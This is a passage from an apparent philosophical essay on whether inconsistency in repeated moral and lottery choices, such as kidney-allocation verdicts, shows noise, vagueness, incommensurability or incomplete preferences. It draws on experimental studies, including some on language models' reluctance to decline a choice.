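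Suppose x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time. Strong transitivity requires x to beat z at least 80% of the time, moderate transitivity more than 60%, and weak transitivity at least 50%. The rectangles pass the moderate test, since 67% lies between 50% and 85%, and so do the lotteries. With five options, moderate transitivity still excludes more than sixteen in seventeen of the orderings of choice rates that weak transitivity allows.

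Dissimilar options would also be harder to compare. Suppose the child's feelings about cycling fluctuate. Overestimating how much fun cycling is makes both bicycles seem more valuable, so the error cancels out when the child compares them, but not when the child compares a bicycle with the pony. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 when the child compares the two bicycles, and 1 when the child compares either with the pony. If the plain bicycle and the pony have the same value, the bell adds 0.164, and the errors are normally distributed, the child will judge the bicycle with the bell better than the plain one 95% of the time, and better than the pony 57% of the time.

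This removes most of the coincidence that the Boltzmann rule required. The plain bicycle and the pony can now differ in value by about three quarters of the bell's value and still split between 45–55 and 55–45.

For the patients, the shared error might be a misjudgment of how much waiting time matters, which would affect A and A+ equally. But the same pattern appears if people may legitimately differ about how much it matters. In the earlier example with two values, every permissible weight favoured the improved A over the old one, yet only 66% favoured it over B. The verdict rates are the same whether we call the varying weight an error or a permissible choice.

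Choice rates do contain some information about distance. He and Natenzon show that any moderate utility model that fits the child's choices must place the two bicycles closer to each other than the better bicycle is to the pony. But we infer these distances from the same choices they are supposed to explain. For rectangles, we can check the inferred distances against measured heights and widths. It is less clear whether two patients' claims are far apart, because the claims could differ greatly in medical detail but little in anything that matters morally.

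Moderate transitivity can fail too. In a moderate utility model, the option with the higher value always wins more than half the time, so majority verdicts can't form a cycle. In a random utility model, each verdict follows one complete ranking drawn at random, so majority verdicts can form a cycle. They would if a judge drew at random from the three orderings that made "almost better" cyclic. As *Transitivity of preferences* points out, such a cycle does not imply that the person ever had intransitive preferences. It would, however, rule out a moderate utility model, in which the judge has a single set of values and makes errors in applying them. None of the experiments above concerned moral verdicts, though researchers have also tested moral preferences for transitivity.

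### Vagueness, ignorance and transitivity

Espinoza (2008) raises a parallel objection in *The small improvement argument*, holding that the numbered argument does not distinguish incomparability from an indeterminacy that may arise because "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as" are vague.

Supervaluationism shows how this could happen. If the comparison of A+ with B is a borderline case, A+'s claim is stronger on some admissible ways of making "stronger" precise but not on others. The third premise, that A+'s claim is not stronger than B's, is then neither true nor false, so the argument can't rely on it. We could weaken the premise to say only that it is *not true* that A+'s claim is stronger, and weaken the first premise in the same way. But then the conclusion is only that none of the three relations truly holds between A and B, which supervaluationists already accept for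 borderline cases. They can still maintain that either one claim is stronger or the two are equal.

An epistemicist would say the judge has mistaken ignorance of a ranking for the absence of one. Suppose that B's claim has a strength of 10, A's 9.7 and A+'s 9.8. B's claim is the strongest, so the first premise is false, and the extra week of life is too small to close the gap. If the judge can detect a difference of 0.1 between two nearly identical patients but not a difference of 0.3 between two very different ones, the judge will hesitate both before and after the improvement.

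The rectangle experiment makes this reply more plausible, because it shows that people miss differences between dissimilar things that they notice between similar ones. But we can confirm with a ruler that one rectangle is larger, while the epistemicist has to assume a corresponding difference between the patients. The reply is also incompatible with a single temperature for all pairs, because the judge's hesitation has to come from larger errors in some comparisons than in others, as in a moderate utility model.

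Raleigh instead objects that the argument presupposes transitivity. Its fourth premise assumes that if x is better than y, and y and z are equal, then x is better than z. Someone who is more confident that one of the three usual relations always holds can reject transitivity instead. On that view, if neither A's claim nor B's is stronger, the two must be equal. But A+'s claim is stronger than A's and not stronger than B's, so transitivity fails. The judgments about the patients, transitivity, and the view that one of the three relations always holds can't all be correct, and the argument doesn't establish which to give up.

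One could also reject the judgments. The legal philosopher Donald Regan argues that a fully rational person would never conclude that neither option is better and that a slight improvement makes no difference. They would conclude only that they were uncertain how the options compare.

Rejecting transitivity may seem the least attractive of these choices. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences could be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Critics, as Raleigh reports, reply that someone who foresees this can refuse to trade, though others have since designed a series of trades meant to defeat that reply. Temkin's view that an option's value can depend on what we compare it with would also make failures of transitivity easier to understand. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, but argues that the small-improvement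 argument can't settle the question.

None of this would help defend the Boltzmann rule, which gives each option a single number. Anyone who uses it must accept transitivity and that one of the three relations always holds, and so must reject the judgments about the patients, as Regan does.

### Indifference or indecision

Economists have tried to distinguish a tie from an unresolved comparison using only people's choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, consider a person with fixed preferences who chooses differently from the same options on different occasions. The person may be indifferent between the best options and pick one at random. Or the person may be indecisive, with preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked, and pick at random from all the options to which they prefer no alternative.

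They separate indifference from incomparability by requiring that if someone is indifferent between two options, both must compare in the same way with every other option. In their example, a person chooses x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always chooses y over z. Offered all three, the person chooses x half the time and y half the time. If x were tied with both y and z, then y and z would also be tied, and the person would not always choose y over z. So the choices can't come from indifference alone, but we would expect them from someone who prefers y to z and can't compare x with either. Savage's story has the same structure, with the pony as x, the bicycle with the bell as y and the plain bicycle as z.

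The test has a serious limitation, which its inventors acknowledge, because it depends only on whether the person ever chooses an option, not on how often. If someone chooses x over y 99% of the time, the test still allows us to treat the two as tied, although it is more natural to think that the person prefers x and occasionally slips. The Boltzmann rule gives every option some chance of being chosen, so choices made by that rule always pass as indifference, whatever the values and the temperature. It is also hard to establish that someone would *never* choose an option. A person who chooses z over y 1% of the time has an 82% chance of never choosing z in twenty trials.

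A further test uses more information from the rates. Ok and Tserenjigmid test whether choices fit a person who has a complete ranking, usually picks the best option, and sometimes tries the others, with lower-ranked options tried less often. Suppose x still ties with y and with z, but y now beats z 95% of the time instead of always, and the person also chooses y more often than z when all three are available. The ties would require x, y and z to have the same rank, but y's lead over z would require y to rank higher. No complete ranking fits these choices, even though every option sometimes wins.

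The Boltzmann rule can't produce these rates, and neither can any other model that adds independent errors from a single distribution to fixed values. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that choices under such models are always compatible with a complete ranking and occasional experiments. A person whose choices aren't compatible with these doesn't fit any such model, but could still be making correlated errors, as with the two bicycles.

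An additive random utility model gives each option a fixed value and adds a random error to it before every choice. Ok and Tserenjigmid also prove that these choices, which seem to come from someone with a complete ranking who makes mistakes, can also be read as those of someone who makes no mistakes but has incomplete preferences. Their version of the model assumes that the errors for all the options come from the same finite set, and that every combination of errors is possible.

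Suppose three options have values of 1, 2 and 3, and each has an independent error that is equally likely to be −0.7 or +0.7. The second option beats the first unless it has the low error and the first has the high one, so it wins 75% of the time. The third beats the second 75% of the time for the same reason. But the third always beats the first, because at worst it scores 2.3 against 1.7.

We could describe this person as ranking the three options in order but misjudging neighbouring ones a quarter of the time. Or we could say that the person strictly prefers one option to another only if their values differ by more than 1.4, the gap between the largest and smallest errors. The person then prefers the third option to the first and has no settled preference between neighbours, but happens to choose the higher-valued one more often. Both descriptions give exactly the same choice rates, but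 a quarter of the choices between neighbours are mistakes under the first description and none are under the second.

This second reading is empty when errors can be of any size, as with the logistic curve behind the Boltzmann rule. No difference in value then guarantees that the better option wins, so the person has no strict preferences. If errors are bounded, the same parameter can measure either how far a person misjudges the options or how large a difference in value must be before the person has a preference.

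So if A+ reliably beats A but beats B only slightly more often than A does, and each judge is close to a tie between A and B, we can reject any model on which the chance of a verdict depends only on two fixed values, including one with a single temperature for all pairs. Noise could still produce this result if errors grow with the dissimilarity of the options, or if similar options share errors.

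## Repeated verdicts and what their variation shows

To learn how moral verdicts vary, rather than choices between gambles or rectangles, we need to ask the same people the same moral question many times. Boerstler and colleagues did this with two groups in the study with the kidney pair.

### Steady judges in a divided group

The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, most of them about new pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed only the participants who answered at least half of the 600 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

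They measure stability as the share of a person's answers about a pair of patients that match that person's more frequent answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten scores 80%.

| Pair | Group's answers | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs, second study | over 99% for one patient | 99.0–99.6% |
| Divided pair, first study | 59–41 | 89.7% |
| First divided pair, second study | 63–37 | 85.8% |
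| The kidney pair, second study | 53–47 | 86.4% |
| Third divided pair, second study | 72–28 | 87.9% |

People therefore departed from their usual answer 10–14% of the time on the divided pairs. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%.) The group's split ranged from 53–47 to 72–28 across these pairs, but individuals' consistency hardly changed. If everyone had shared the same chance of favouring each patient, individuals would have been more consistent on the pairs where the group's split was more lopsided.

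The measure can't fall below 50%, because one of the two answers must make up at least half the total. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would usually score higher than that, since one side usually comes up more often than the other. They would score 62% on average over ten presentations, and 59% over the twenty in the second study.

An average of 86.4% could therefore come from quite different groups. If two thirds of the participants always gave the same answer and the rest tossed a coin, the average would be 86.3%. It would also be about 86% if participants occasionally changed their answers, all at the same rate. The individual scores for the kidney pair lie between these extremes. Fifteen participants always gave the same answer, another fifteen did so at least 90% of the time, and eight scored below 70%.

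A temperature fitted to the pooled answers describes hardly any of these people. If we take the difference in value between the two patients as one unit, the pooled share of 52.9% gives T = 8.6. A judge who repeats their usual answer 86.4% of the time has T = 0.54, about one-sixteenth as high. Fitting one temperature to the pooled answers treats disagreement between judges as inconsistency within each judge. This is a reason not to use one temperature for a whole group, but it isn't evidence against any of the three views, because the steady disagreement could come from judges who are consistently mistaken, who draw a vague boundary in different places, or who settle on different permissible weights.

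Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then used the models to predict a verdict for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from one person's different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Models of a simulated judge who always followed the same rule agreed on only 88.6%, because a model can't learn a rule perfectly from 60 answers. On this measure, people agree with themselves only a little more than with one another. But the comparison between people used models trained on all of each person's sessions, which probably made them more accurate, so the real gap may be larger.

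### Close calls and slow answers

Carelessness explains little of the wavering. Participants in the second study could change each answer after giving it, but they did so less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when their answer differed from their usual one. For the kidney pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on these answers and 9.1 seconds on the others.

Boerstler and colleagues scored both patients in each pair using feature weights fitted for each participant. Answers to divided pairs were less stable when the two scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the difference in scores). They describe this as an effect of difficulty, but they inferred difficulty from the scores and did not ask participants how hard they found each pair. The scores were also based partly on the same answers whose stability they were meant to explain.

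Keswani and colleagues removed that circularity in a larger study of 404 participants. They estimated the weights only from pairs that appeared once, and still found that people wavered more when the two patients' scores were close. People who took more features into account also wavered more, as did those who took longer to answer.

These findings count against the idea that people make errors at the same rate on every question. They don't favour the noise model over its rivals, because variation depends on the question under all of them. Under the Boltzmann rule, verdicts vary most when two values are close. If judges draw thresholds at random from the admissible ones, their verdicts vary most when half of those thresholds give one verdict on the act and half give the other. If judges instead draw at random from the permissible weights, their verdicts vary less as more of those weights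 favour the same patient.

### One noisy ranking or many rankings

*Perspectives on Psychological Science* published a more direct test, *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, which analysed the moral choices of 28 people one by one. It compared three models:

- In the weak utility model, a person has one fixed ranking and chooses the higher-ranked option more than half the time. Errors can otherwise be as frequent as we like.
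- A stricter version also has one fixed ranking but allows only a low rate of error.
- In the random utility model, the person draws a complete ranking at random each time.

Everyone's choices were consistent with the first and third models, but the stricter version did badly. Bayesian model selection, a statistical comparison, favoured random rankings overall.

We can see how the first and third models differ by looking at how often a person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Any complete ranking of the three options agrees with one or two of these choices, so if rankings vary at random, the three rates must add up to between 100% and 200%.

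Suppose someone ranks x above y and y above z, and makes a mistake 5% of the time when comparing neighbours but 25% of the time when comparing x with z. They then put x above y 95% of the time, y above z 95% of the time, and z above x 25% of the time. These rates add up to 215%, which the weak utility model allows but the random utility model doesn't. Conversely, random rankings can produce majority cycles, as the three orderings that made "almost better" cyclic did, and the weak utility model rules such cycles out.

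Bayesian model selection favours the model that made the observed choices more probable, so it penalises a model that would have fitted almost any set of choices. With three options, random rankings allow two thirds of the possible combinations of choice rates, and the weak utility model allows three quarters.

The result doesn't rule out the noise model, because the Boltzmann rule is itself a random utility model. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, explain why models that add random errors to fixed values are equivalent to random rankings. Each draw of the errors gives every option a total, and the choice follows the order of those totals. We can write the Boltzmann rule in this way by giving each option its own error. So the 28-person study rejects a single ranking with rare errors, which corresponds to a low temperature, but it doesn't reject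 the Boltzmann rule at higher temperatures.

The result also doesn't show that the moral options were incommensurable, although a random utility model has the same form as a set of permissible orderings. Hájek and Rabinowicz add up the weights of the orderings that rank A above B, and a random utility model adds up their probabilities instead. Suppose a judge ranks patients by years of life gained on seven days out of ten and by waiting time on the other three. In the kidney pair, B would gain more years and A has waited longer, so 70% of this judge's verdicts favor B.

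If both orderings are permissible, none of those verdicts need be a mistake. But the same 70% would come from a judge who turns to waiting time only when tired, one who changed opinion seven tenths of the way through the study, or one who shifts between two admissible ways of making "stronger claim" precise. The model measures how often each ranking occurs, not whether the judge was entitled to use it, so the 28-person study doesn't count against any of the three views.

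### Changes of mind

The order of the answers can rule out some of these explanations. A judge who tosses a coin for each of ten answers will switch between A and B 4.5 times on average, while a judge who changes opinion halfway through will switch only once. Both give each patient about half the verdicts, so fitting a single temperature to each judge's verdicts would not distinguish them.

Keswani and colleagues found slight evidence of gradual change. Models fitted to the same person's sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. If each person had kept one set of values and one temperature, or one fixed distribution of rankings, the gap between sessions would not have affected how closely the models agreed.

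The steadier participants also relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. This could be a sign of fatigue, since considering one feature takes less effort than considering eight. It could also mean that they had worked out what they thought. Their earlier answers are the better guide to their moral views if they were tired, but their later answers are better if they had worked out what they thought.

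Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether reasoning explains such changes. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the person should do it. A week later, 14% of the ratings had crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. This happened to 20% of ratings for a case of diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one, and 8% for a case of a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient to provide organs for five others. A little over half the participants reversed at least one rating.

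If people had changed their minds for good reasons, their new answers would probably last. After another week, 241 of the original participants rated the dilemmas again. Those who had reversed a rating had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about a dilemma had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People can be wrong about why they changed an answer, so these self-reports are weaker evidence than the repeated reversals.

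Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas seem fairly typical in their stability. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared them with responses to two standard questionnaires about moral values and found similar stability.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that such judgments are unreliable, because incompatible judgments about the same act can't both be correct. This inference is reasonable if there is a sharp moral fact. If errors are independent, an 8% chance of a wrong answer on each occasion would produce reversals 14% of the time. But this estimate leaves out mistakes that people make every time, since those never cause a reversal.

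The inference is weaker if the dilemma is a borderline case. "She should push the switch" and "she should not" still can't both be true, but it may be that neither is determinately false, and someone who switches between them may know all there is to know. We would expect people to reverse their verdicts without a reason if they sample thresholds or weights, but also if they make random errors.

### When the question changes the verdict

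In the experiments described so far, answers varied even though the question stayed the same. In other experiments, changing how the question is asked shifts verdicts in a predictable direction.

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with a total of 719 participants. The studies compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People judged the direct killing worse when they rated the two actions separately, but better when they saw both together. Which action they judged worse also depended on whether they chose between the actions, rated them, or did a matching task, in which people typically supply the number that would make two options equally good.

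Changing the temperature can't produce such a reversal, because under the Boltzmann rule the option with the higher value always keeps the majority. To fit these results, we would have to let the values depend on the task. Someone who believes in a sharp moral fact can still say that one way of asking misleads people, creating a shared bias that more judges can't remove. If the actions are incommensurable, or the comparison is a borderline case, each task may instead lead people towards a different permissible weighting. But then the share of verdicts depends on the task, so we can't treat it as the share of permissible orderings or admissible thresholds.

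Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, changed the alternatives instead. They adapted an experiment on gambles by the psychologist Douglas Wedell, in which people might choose among these three:

| Option | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $25 |
| B | 30% | $33 |
| Decoy | 40% | $22 |

The decoy is plainly worse than A, yet people choose A more often when the decoy is present than when the third option is a worse version of B. Hao and Lewis turned the gambles into rescue plans after a natural disaster, keeping the same probabilities and values, and found almost the same pattern. The effect also appeared, to varying degrees, in other ethical dilemmas, including some without numbers.

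This conflicts with the axiom behind the Boltzmann rule that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on the other options. It also conflicts with models in which people draw a ranking at random, if every ranking they might draw puts each decoy below the option it resembles. The decoy then never comes first, so a person chooses A whenever the ranking puts A above B, which should happen equally often with either decoy. The same reasoning applies if people draw at random from the permissible orderings or the admissible thresholds, because none of these would put the worse version of a plan above the better one. The effect of the decoys therefore counts against any simple account in which people reach their verdicts by sampling from a fixed set, but it leaves open whether one plan is really better.

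Some answers may not express a judgment at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined the kind of ratings that developers use to train language models. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated two requests for ways to disable a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which differed only in wording, at 100 and 0 for harmfulness. Across such pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

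Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random utility models can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a systematic response to wording. All three views of graded verdicts assume that the judge was trying to answer the question, but for the greeting there may have been no opinion to measure.

They also found that the less consistent raters judged requests less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Errors that were equally likely in either direction would not produce this gap. The limits of the scale may explain part of it, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

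### Using response times to separate noise from preference

Choice rates alone can mislead us about which option a person prefers. Suppose a judge thinks B's claim to the kidney is stronger by one unit. The judge's errors favour A by two units 60% of the time and B by three units 40% of the time, so they average zero. A then seems stronger by one unit on 60% of occasions and B by four units on the rest, so the judge usually picks A despite an underlying preference for B.

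Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can expose such cases. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better, so this judge would pick B quickly and A slowly. Their test requires the following condition to hold for every length of time t:

P(x over y) × F(x, t) ≥ P(y over x) × F(y, t)

F(x, t) is the share of the choices of x made within t seconds, and F(y, t) is the same for y. The condition means that, whatever the time limit, the person has chosen x within it at least as often as y. If so, the person prefers x to y or is indifferent. This holds for any shape of the errors, provided that they average zero and that stronger preferences produce faster choices. If x is also strictly ahead at some time limit, the preference is strict. The judge in the example fails the test for A, because the quickest verdicts all favour B.

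If the test shows that someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, neither a single ranking with random errors nor a distribution of complete rankings can explain the cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries, and found a substantial number of such cycles.

Majority choices formed a cycle in 20.6% of the cases where one was possible in the first experiment, and in 15.4% in the second. Cycles made up entirely of fast decisions accounted for 11% of the possible cases in the first experiment and 14% in the second, although cycles should usually have included a slow decision if noise had produced most of them. Often, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the better chance for a much larger prize.

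For lotteries, this is strong evidence against any model that gives each option one number, including the Boltzmann rule. It also weakens Hanson's argument that cycles in our moral intuitions are probably errors, since cycles of choice can evidently be more than random noise. A sharp moral fact could still exist, because the test measures only what a person prefers, and preferences can be mistaken. An influence that always shifts someone's choices in the same direction, such as the wording of a question, would count as part of the preference.

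We also can't assume that moral judgments contain such cycles. Any cycle the response-time test reveals also appears in the person's majority choices, and the choices of all 28 people in the study of moral preferences were consistent with having no cycles.

The test could be more useful for the kidney pair, where participants were slower on average when they departed from their usual answer. That is roughly the pattern the test requires, but it would have to hold for each judge at every time limit. If it did, a judge's usual answer would reveal a real preference and the unusual answers would be noise. Some judges would then favour patient A and others patient B, and their response times could not show whether either group was mistaken.

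## What people do when they may decline to choose

In the studies of repeated verdicts, participants had to name one of the two patients. A participant who thinks neither patient has the stronger claim must still give an answer, and may say A today and B next week. A noise model treats at least one of those answers as an error. A participant who had a firm view but sometimes made mistakes would produce the same data.

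### How forced answers can look like errors

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a fully rational judge can look error-prone when forced to choose. The judge cares about two values but has no fixed exchange rate between them. When one option is better on the first value and the other is better on the second, the judge would decline to choose if allowed. If forced to answer, the judge gives the first value some weight w and the second 1 − w. This weight varies a little between occasions, so the judge's answers can vary too.

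Let D₁ and D₂ be A's lead over B on the two values, with a negative number meaning that A is behind. If w has an average of t and a standard deviation of τ, A's weighted lead has an average of tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂ and a standard deviation of τ × |D₁ − D₂|. So when τ is small:

P(A over B) ≈ Φ( (tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂) / (τ × |D₁ − D₂|) )

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula matches Thurstone's noise model, except that the size of the "error" now depends on the pair.

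In the earlier example with two values, A scored 8 and 2 and B scored 3 and 6, so A's leads are 5 and −4. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, A's weighted lead averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and A wins 71% of the time. Against an option that scores 7.5 and 1.5, A's average lead is again 0.5. But A is now ahead on both values, so it wins whatever the weight, and the judge seems perfectly reliable despite seeming erratic about A and B.

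Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this judge from one who has a single scale of value but can't detect small differences on it. The second judge can avoid mistakes if allowed to answer "I can't tell", but will sometimes name the worse option if forced to choose. The first judge's reversals are not mistakes of this kind, because neither option was better on both values.

A defender of the noise model could reply that the first judge does have a ranking. Benavoli and colleagues describe t as the weight the judge intends to use, so we could treat the ranking at that weight as the judge's real view and every departure from it as an error. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that such reversals are errors, but it does show that forced choices can't settle whether they are. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models without an option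 to call two answers incomparable.

### Adding a coin to the kidney questions

The obvious remedy is to let people decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups the same 15 pairs of kidney patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of child dependents. One group had to choose a patient from each pair, while the other could also answer "flip a coin". In the table, the majority patient is the one in each pair who got more votes.

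| Group | Votes for the majority patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who could flip a coin did so in 30% of their answers. If a coin flip meant that someone was indifferent between the patients, we could count it as half a vote for each. The majority patients would then get 77% of the votes, but they got 83% in the group that had to choose. Leaving out the coin flips gives 89%, which is too high. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of treating the coin flips at the 1% significance level.

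If the two groups were otherwise alike, the coin-flippers would have favoured the majority patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose, since that rate would bring their whole group to the other group's 83%. Many of them apparently preferred one patient but chose not to act on that preference.

Forced choice can conceal hesitation as well as make it look like error. For one pair, people who had to choose split 54 to 6. Under the Boltzmann rule, a 90% share means that the difference in value is 2.2 times the temperature, so the choice looks easy. But 35 of the 62 people who were allowed to flip a coin did so.

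McElfresh and colleagues describe a case with nothing to trade off, in which two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to pick, but even here most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Incommensurability is a poor explanation, because the patients differ in only one respect and people agree on which patient it favors. Participants had read that a patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year. They may have thought that one drink a week was too small a difference to decide who lives, and that a coin at least gives both patients a chance. If so, they were answering a question about what to do, and might still have said that the lighter drinker had a very slightly stronger claim.

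### Five possible reasons for indecision

McElfresh and colleagues turned five possible reasons for indecision into formal models. Each model gives a score to "A", "B" and "flip a coin", and the chance of each answer is proportional to exp(score). This is the Boltzmann rule with the temperature fixed at 1 and the coin as a third option. In the table, u is how much a person values giving the kidney to a patient, and λ is a threshold fitted to each person. The score for B is the score for A with the patients swapped.

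| Reason for flipping | Score for choosing A | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| The patients are too different | u(A) − u(B) | twice the gap between u(A) and u(B), minus λ |
| Neither is deserving enough | u(A) | λ |
| Both are deserving | u(A) | twice the lower of u(A) and u(B), minus λ |
| The features conflict | A's smallest lead over B on any feature | λ |

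If λ is 1 in the "too similar" model, someone who values the two patients equally flips a coin 58% of the time. The rate falls to 27% if the values differ by 2, and to 5% if they differ by 4.

The models make different predictions about what happens if both patients become more deserving by the same amount, for instance because each has another child to support. If people flip a coin because the patients are too similar, they should flip as often as before, since the gap between the patients stays the same. They should flip more often if they do so because both patients are deserving, and less often if they do so because neither is deserving enough.

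To compare the models, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 new participants 40 random pairs each. They excluded 26 people who never flipped a coin. For each of the other 106, they fitted each model to half of that person's answers and tested it on the rest.

"Too similar" was the best model for 29 people and "both deserving" for 22. "Too different" was best for 11, which surprised the researchers, and "neither deserving" for 8. The conflict model was best for nobody, a standard choice model for 5 people and random guessing for 1. A small neural network was best for the remaining 30, but it typically did slightly worse than random guessing, probably because 20 answers were too few to train it.

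The model that best predicted a person's answers is only weak evidence of how that person decides. The "both deserving" model typically assigned a probability of about 44% to the answer a person chose, and the conflict model about 39%, compared with 33% for random guessing. With margins this small and only 20 test answers per person, chance must have determined which model did best for some people.

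We can also learn little about incommensurability from the failure of the conflict model. In that model, an advantage on one feature can never make up for a disadvantage on another, so a patient who is forty years younger but has one more drink a week does not have a clear claim. Few people think that way. Someone who considers a range of weights permissible would favour the younger patient here and hesitate only when the trade-off was closer, but none of the five models describes such a person.

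McElfresh and colleagues also fitted the models to 132 people who had to choose a patient. They assumed that people who want to flip a coin but can't will either pick at random or think again until they favor one patient. "Both deserving" was the best model for only one person, so the forced choices gave almost no sign of a reason that seemed to matter to a fifth of the people who could flip. People may stop asking whether both patients are deserving when they can't act on the answer, or the assumption about forced choices may be wrong.

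### Language models and the coin

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put 14 of the same pairs to language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and asked each model about every pair 60 times. When they had to choose, people went against the majority in 17% of their answers, while the figures for individual models ranged from 0.2% to 6.3%.

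The models rarely chose to flip a coin when offered the option, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less often than people. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced "flip a coin" with four other answers: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that the model needs more information. Most models still almost always picked a patient. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined more often with some wordings than with others.

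A noise model fitted to these answers would give a low temperature, but that isn't evidence that the language models were reliable. When Dickerson and colleagues described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 36% of the pairs.

Training can make language models choose a coin flip more often without matching when people choose it. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 human answers, some of which were coin flips. The models then chose the coin often, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also did not choose the coin in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had.

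### Switching on purpose

People sometimes vary their answers even when they know they are facing the same question again. The evidence comes from choices between lotteries for money, so it isn't direct evidence about moral verdicts, but it is relevant to whether variation has to be error.

In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) gave 109 students in Rome ten pairs of lotteries, seven times each. The first four presentations were scattered among other pairs, and the last three came one after another to make the repetition obvious. They had used a pilot study to label pairs as easy or hard, based on how long people took and how much they disagreed.

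| Pairs | Choices that differed from the first, repeats scattered | Choices that differed from the first, repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.3% | 20.4% |
| Hard | 38.4% | 27.1% |

Forgetting and inattention may explain the drop between the columns, but not the switching that remained. Boredom probably doesn't explain that switching either, because people hardly ever switched when one lottery was plainly better.

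The best predictor of switching was a conflict between the features that stood out. In one pair, the first lottery had a 25% chance of paying 30 and otherwise paid 10. The second had a 50% chance of paying 30 but a 37.5% chance of paying nothing. In pairs like this, people were especially likely to switch from their first choice to the lottery with the better chance of the top prize. Neither the difficulty label nor response time predicted switching once the analysis controlled for the lotteries' other features.

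Manghi and colleagues conclude that people switch deliberately, to try for the top prize now and then. People who reported using a strategy did switch somewhat more. But even when people know that a question is a repeat, their attention may still shift between a large prize and the risk of getting nothing, which could change their answer without any plan to vary it. In the analysis that included conflict, people also switched more when the lotteries had closer average payoffs, as a noise model would predict.

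In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested directly whether people like to randomise. The 900 participants, recruited online, could divide their choice between two lotteries, for example 70% on one and 30% on the other. Some used a slider and others made ten separate choices. Later, participants had to divide their choice again, between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made.

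Someone who made the mixture because they liked it better than either lottery should now put everything on the mixture. Someone who preferred the first lottery but chose noisily should again put more than half on that lottery. Participants could also skip a question and accept an unseen mixture that the computer had picked at random. Adeney treats skipping as a sign that people didn't know what they preferred.

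Participants skipped only 10–15% of the questions in the first part. About half of the remaining answers put everything on one lottery. Of the answers that mixed lotteries, 75–80% fitted a noisy preference and fewer than 15% fitted a taste for mixing. Incomplete preferences therefore seem to explain only a small share of the answers.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it look. In one of the slider groups, 76% of the mixtures fitted a noisy preference, but so would 60–69% of randomly picked weights, depending on the simulation method. Adeney also acknowledges that skipping probably understates uncertainty, because people like to answer questions and may distrust a lottery they can't see. The "noisy preference" category also includes people who apply a different set of values on each occasion, so it would include the judge whom Benavoli and colleagues describe,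 even though that judge's preferences are incomplete.

Few people prefer to randomize when choosing between lotteries for their own money, but this finding doesn't carry over to choosing which of two patients gets a kidney. A coin flip gives each patient a chance to live, so fairness can be a reason to randomize there, but it isn't one when only the chooser's own money is at stake.

### Telling indifference from indecision

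Someone may choose to flip a coin because the options are equally good, or because they can't compare the options. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, devised a way to detect the first reason. In the experiment, 138 participants saw 50 menus of gift cards and could choose as many items from each menu as they liked. At the end, the computer picked one menu at random for payment.

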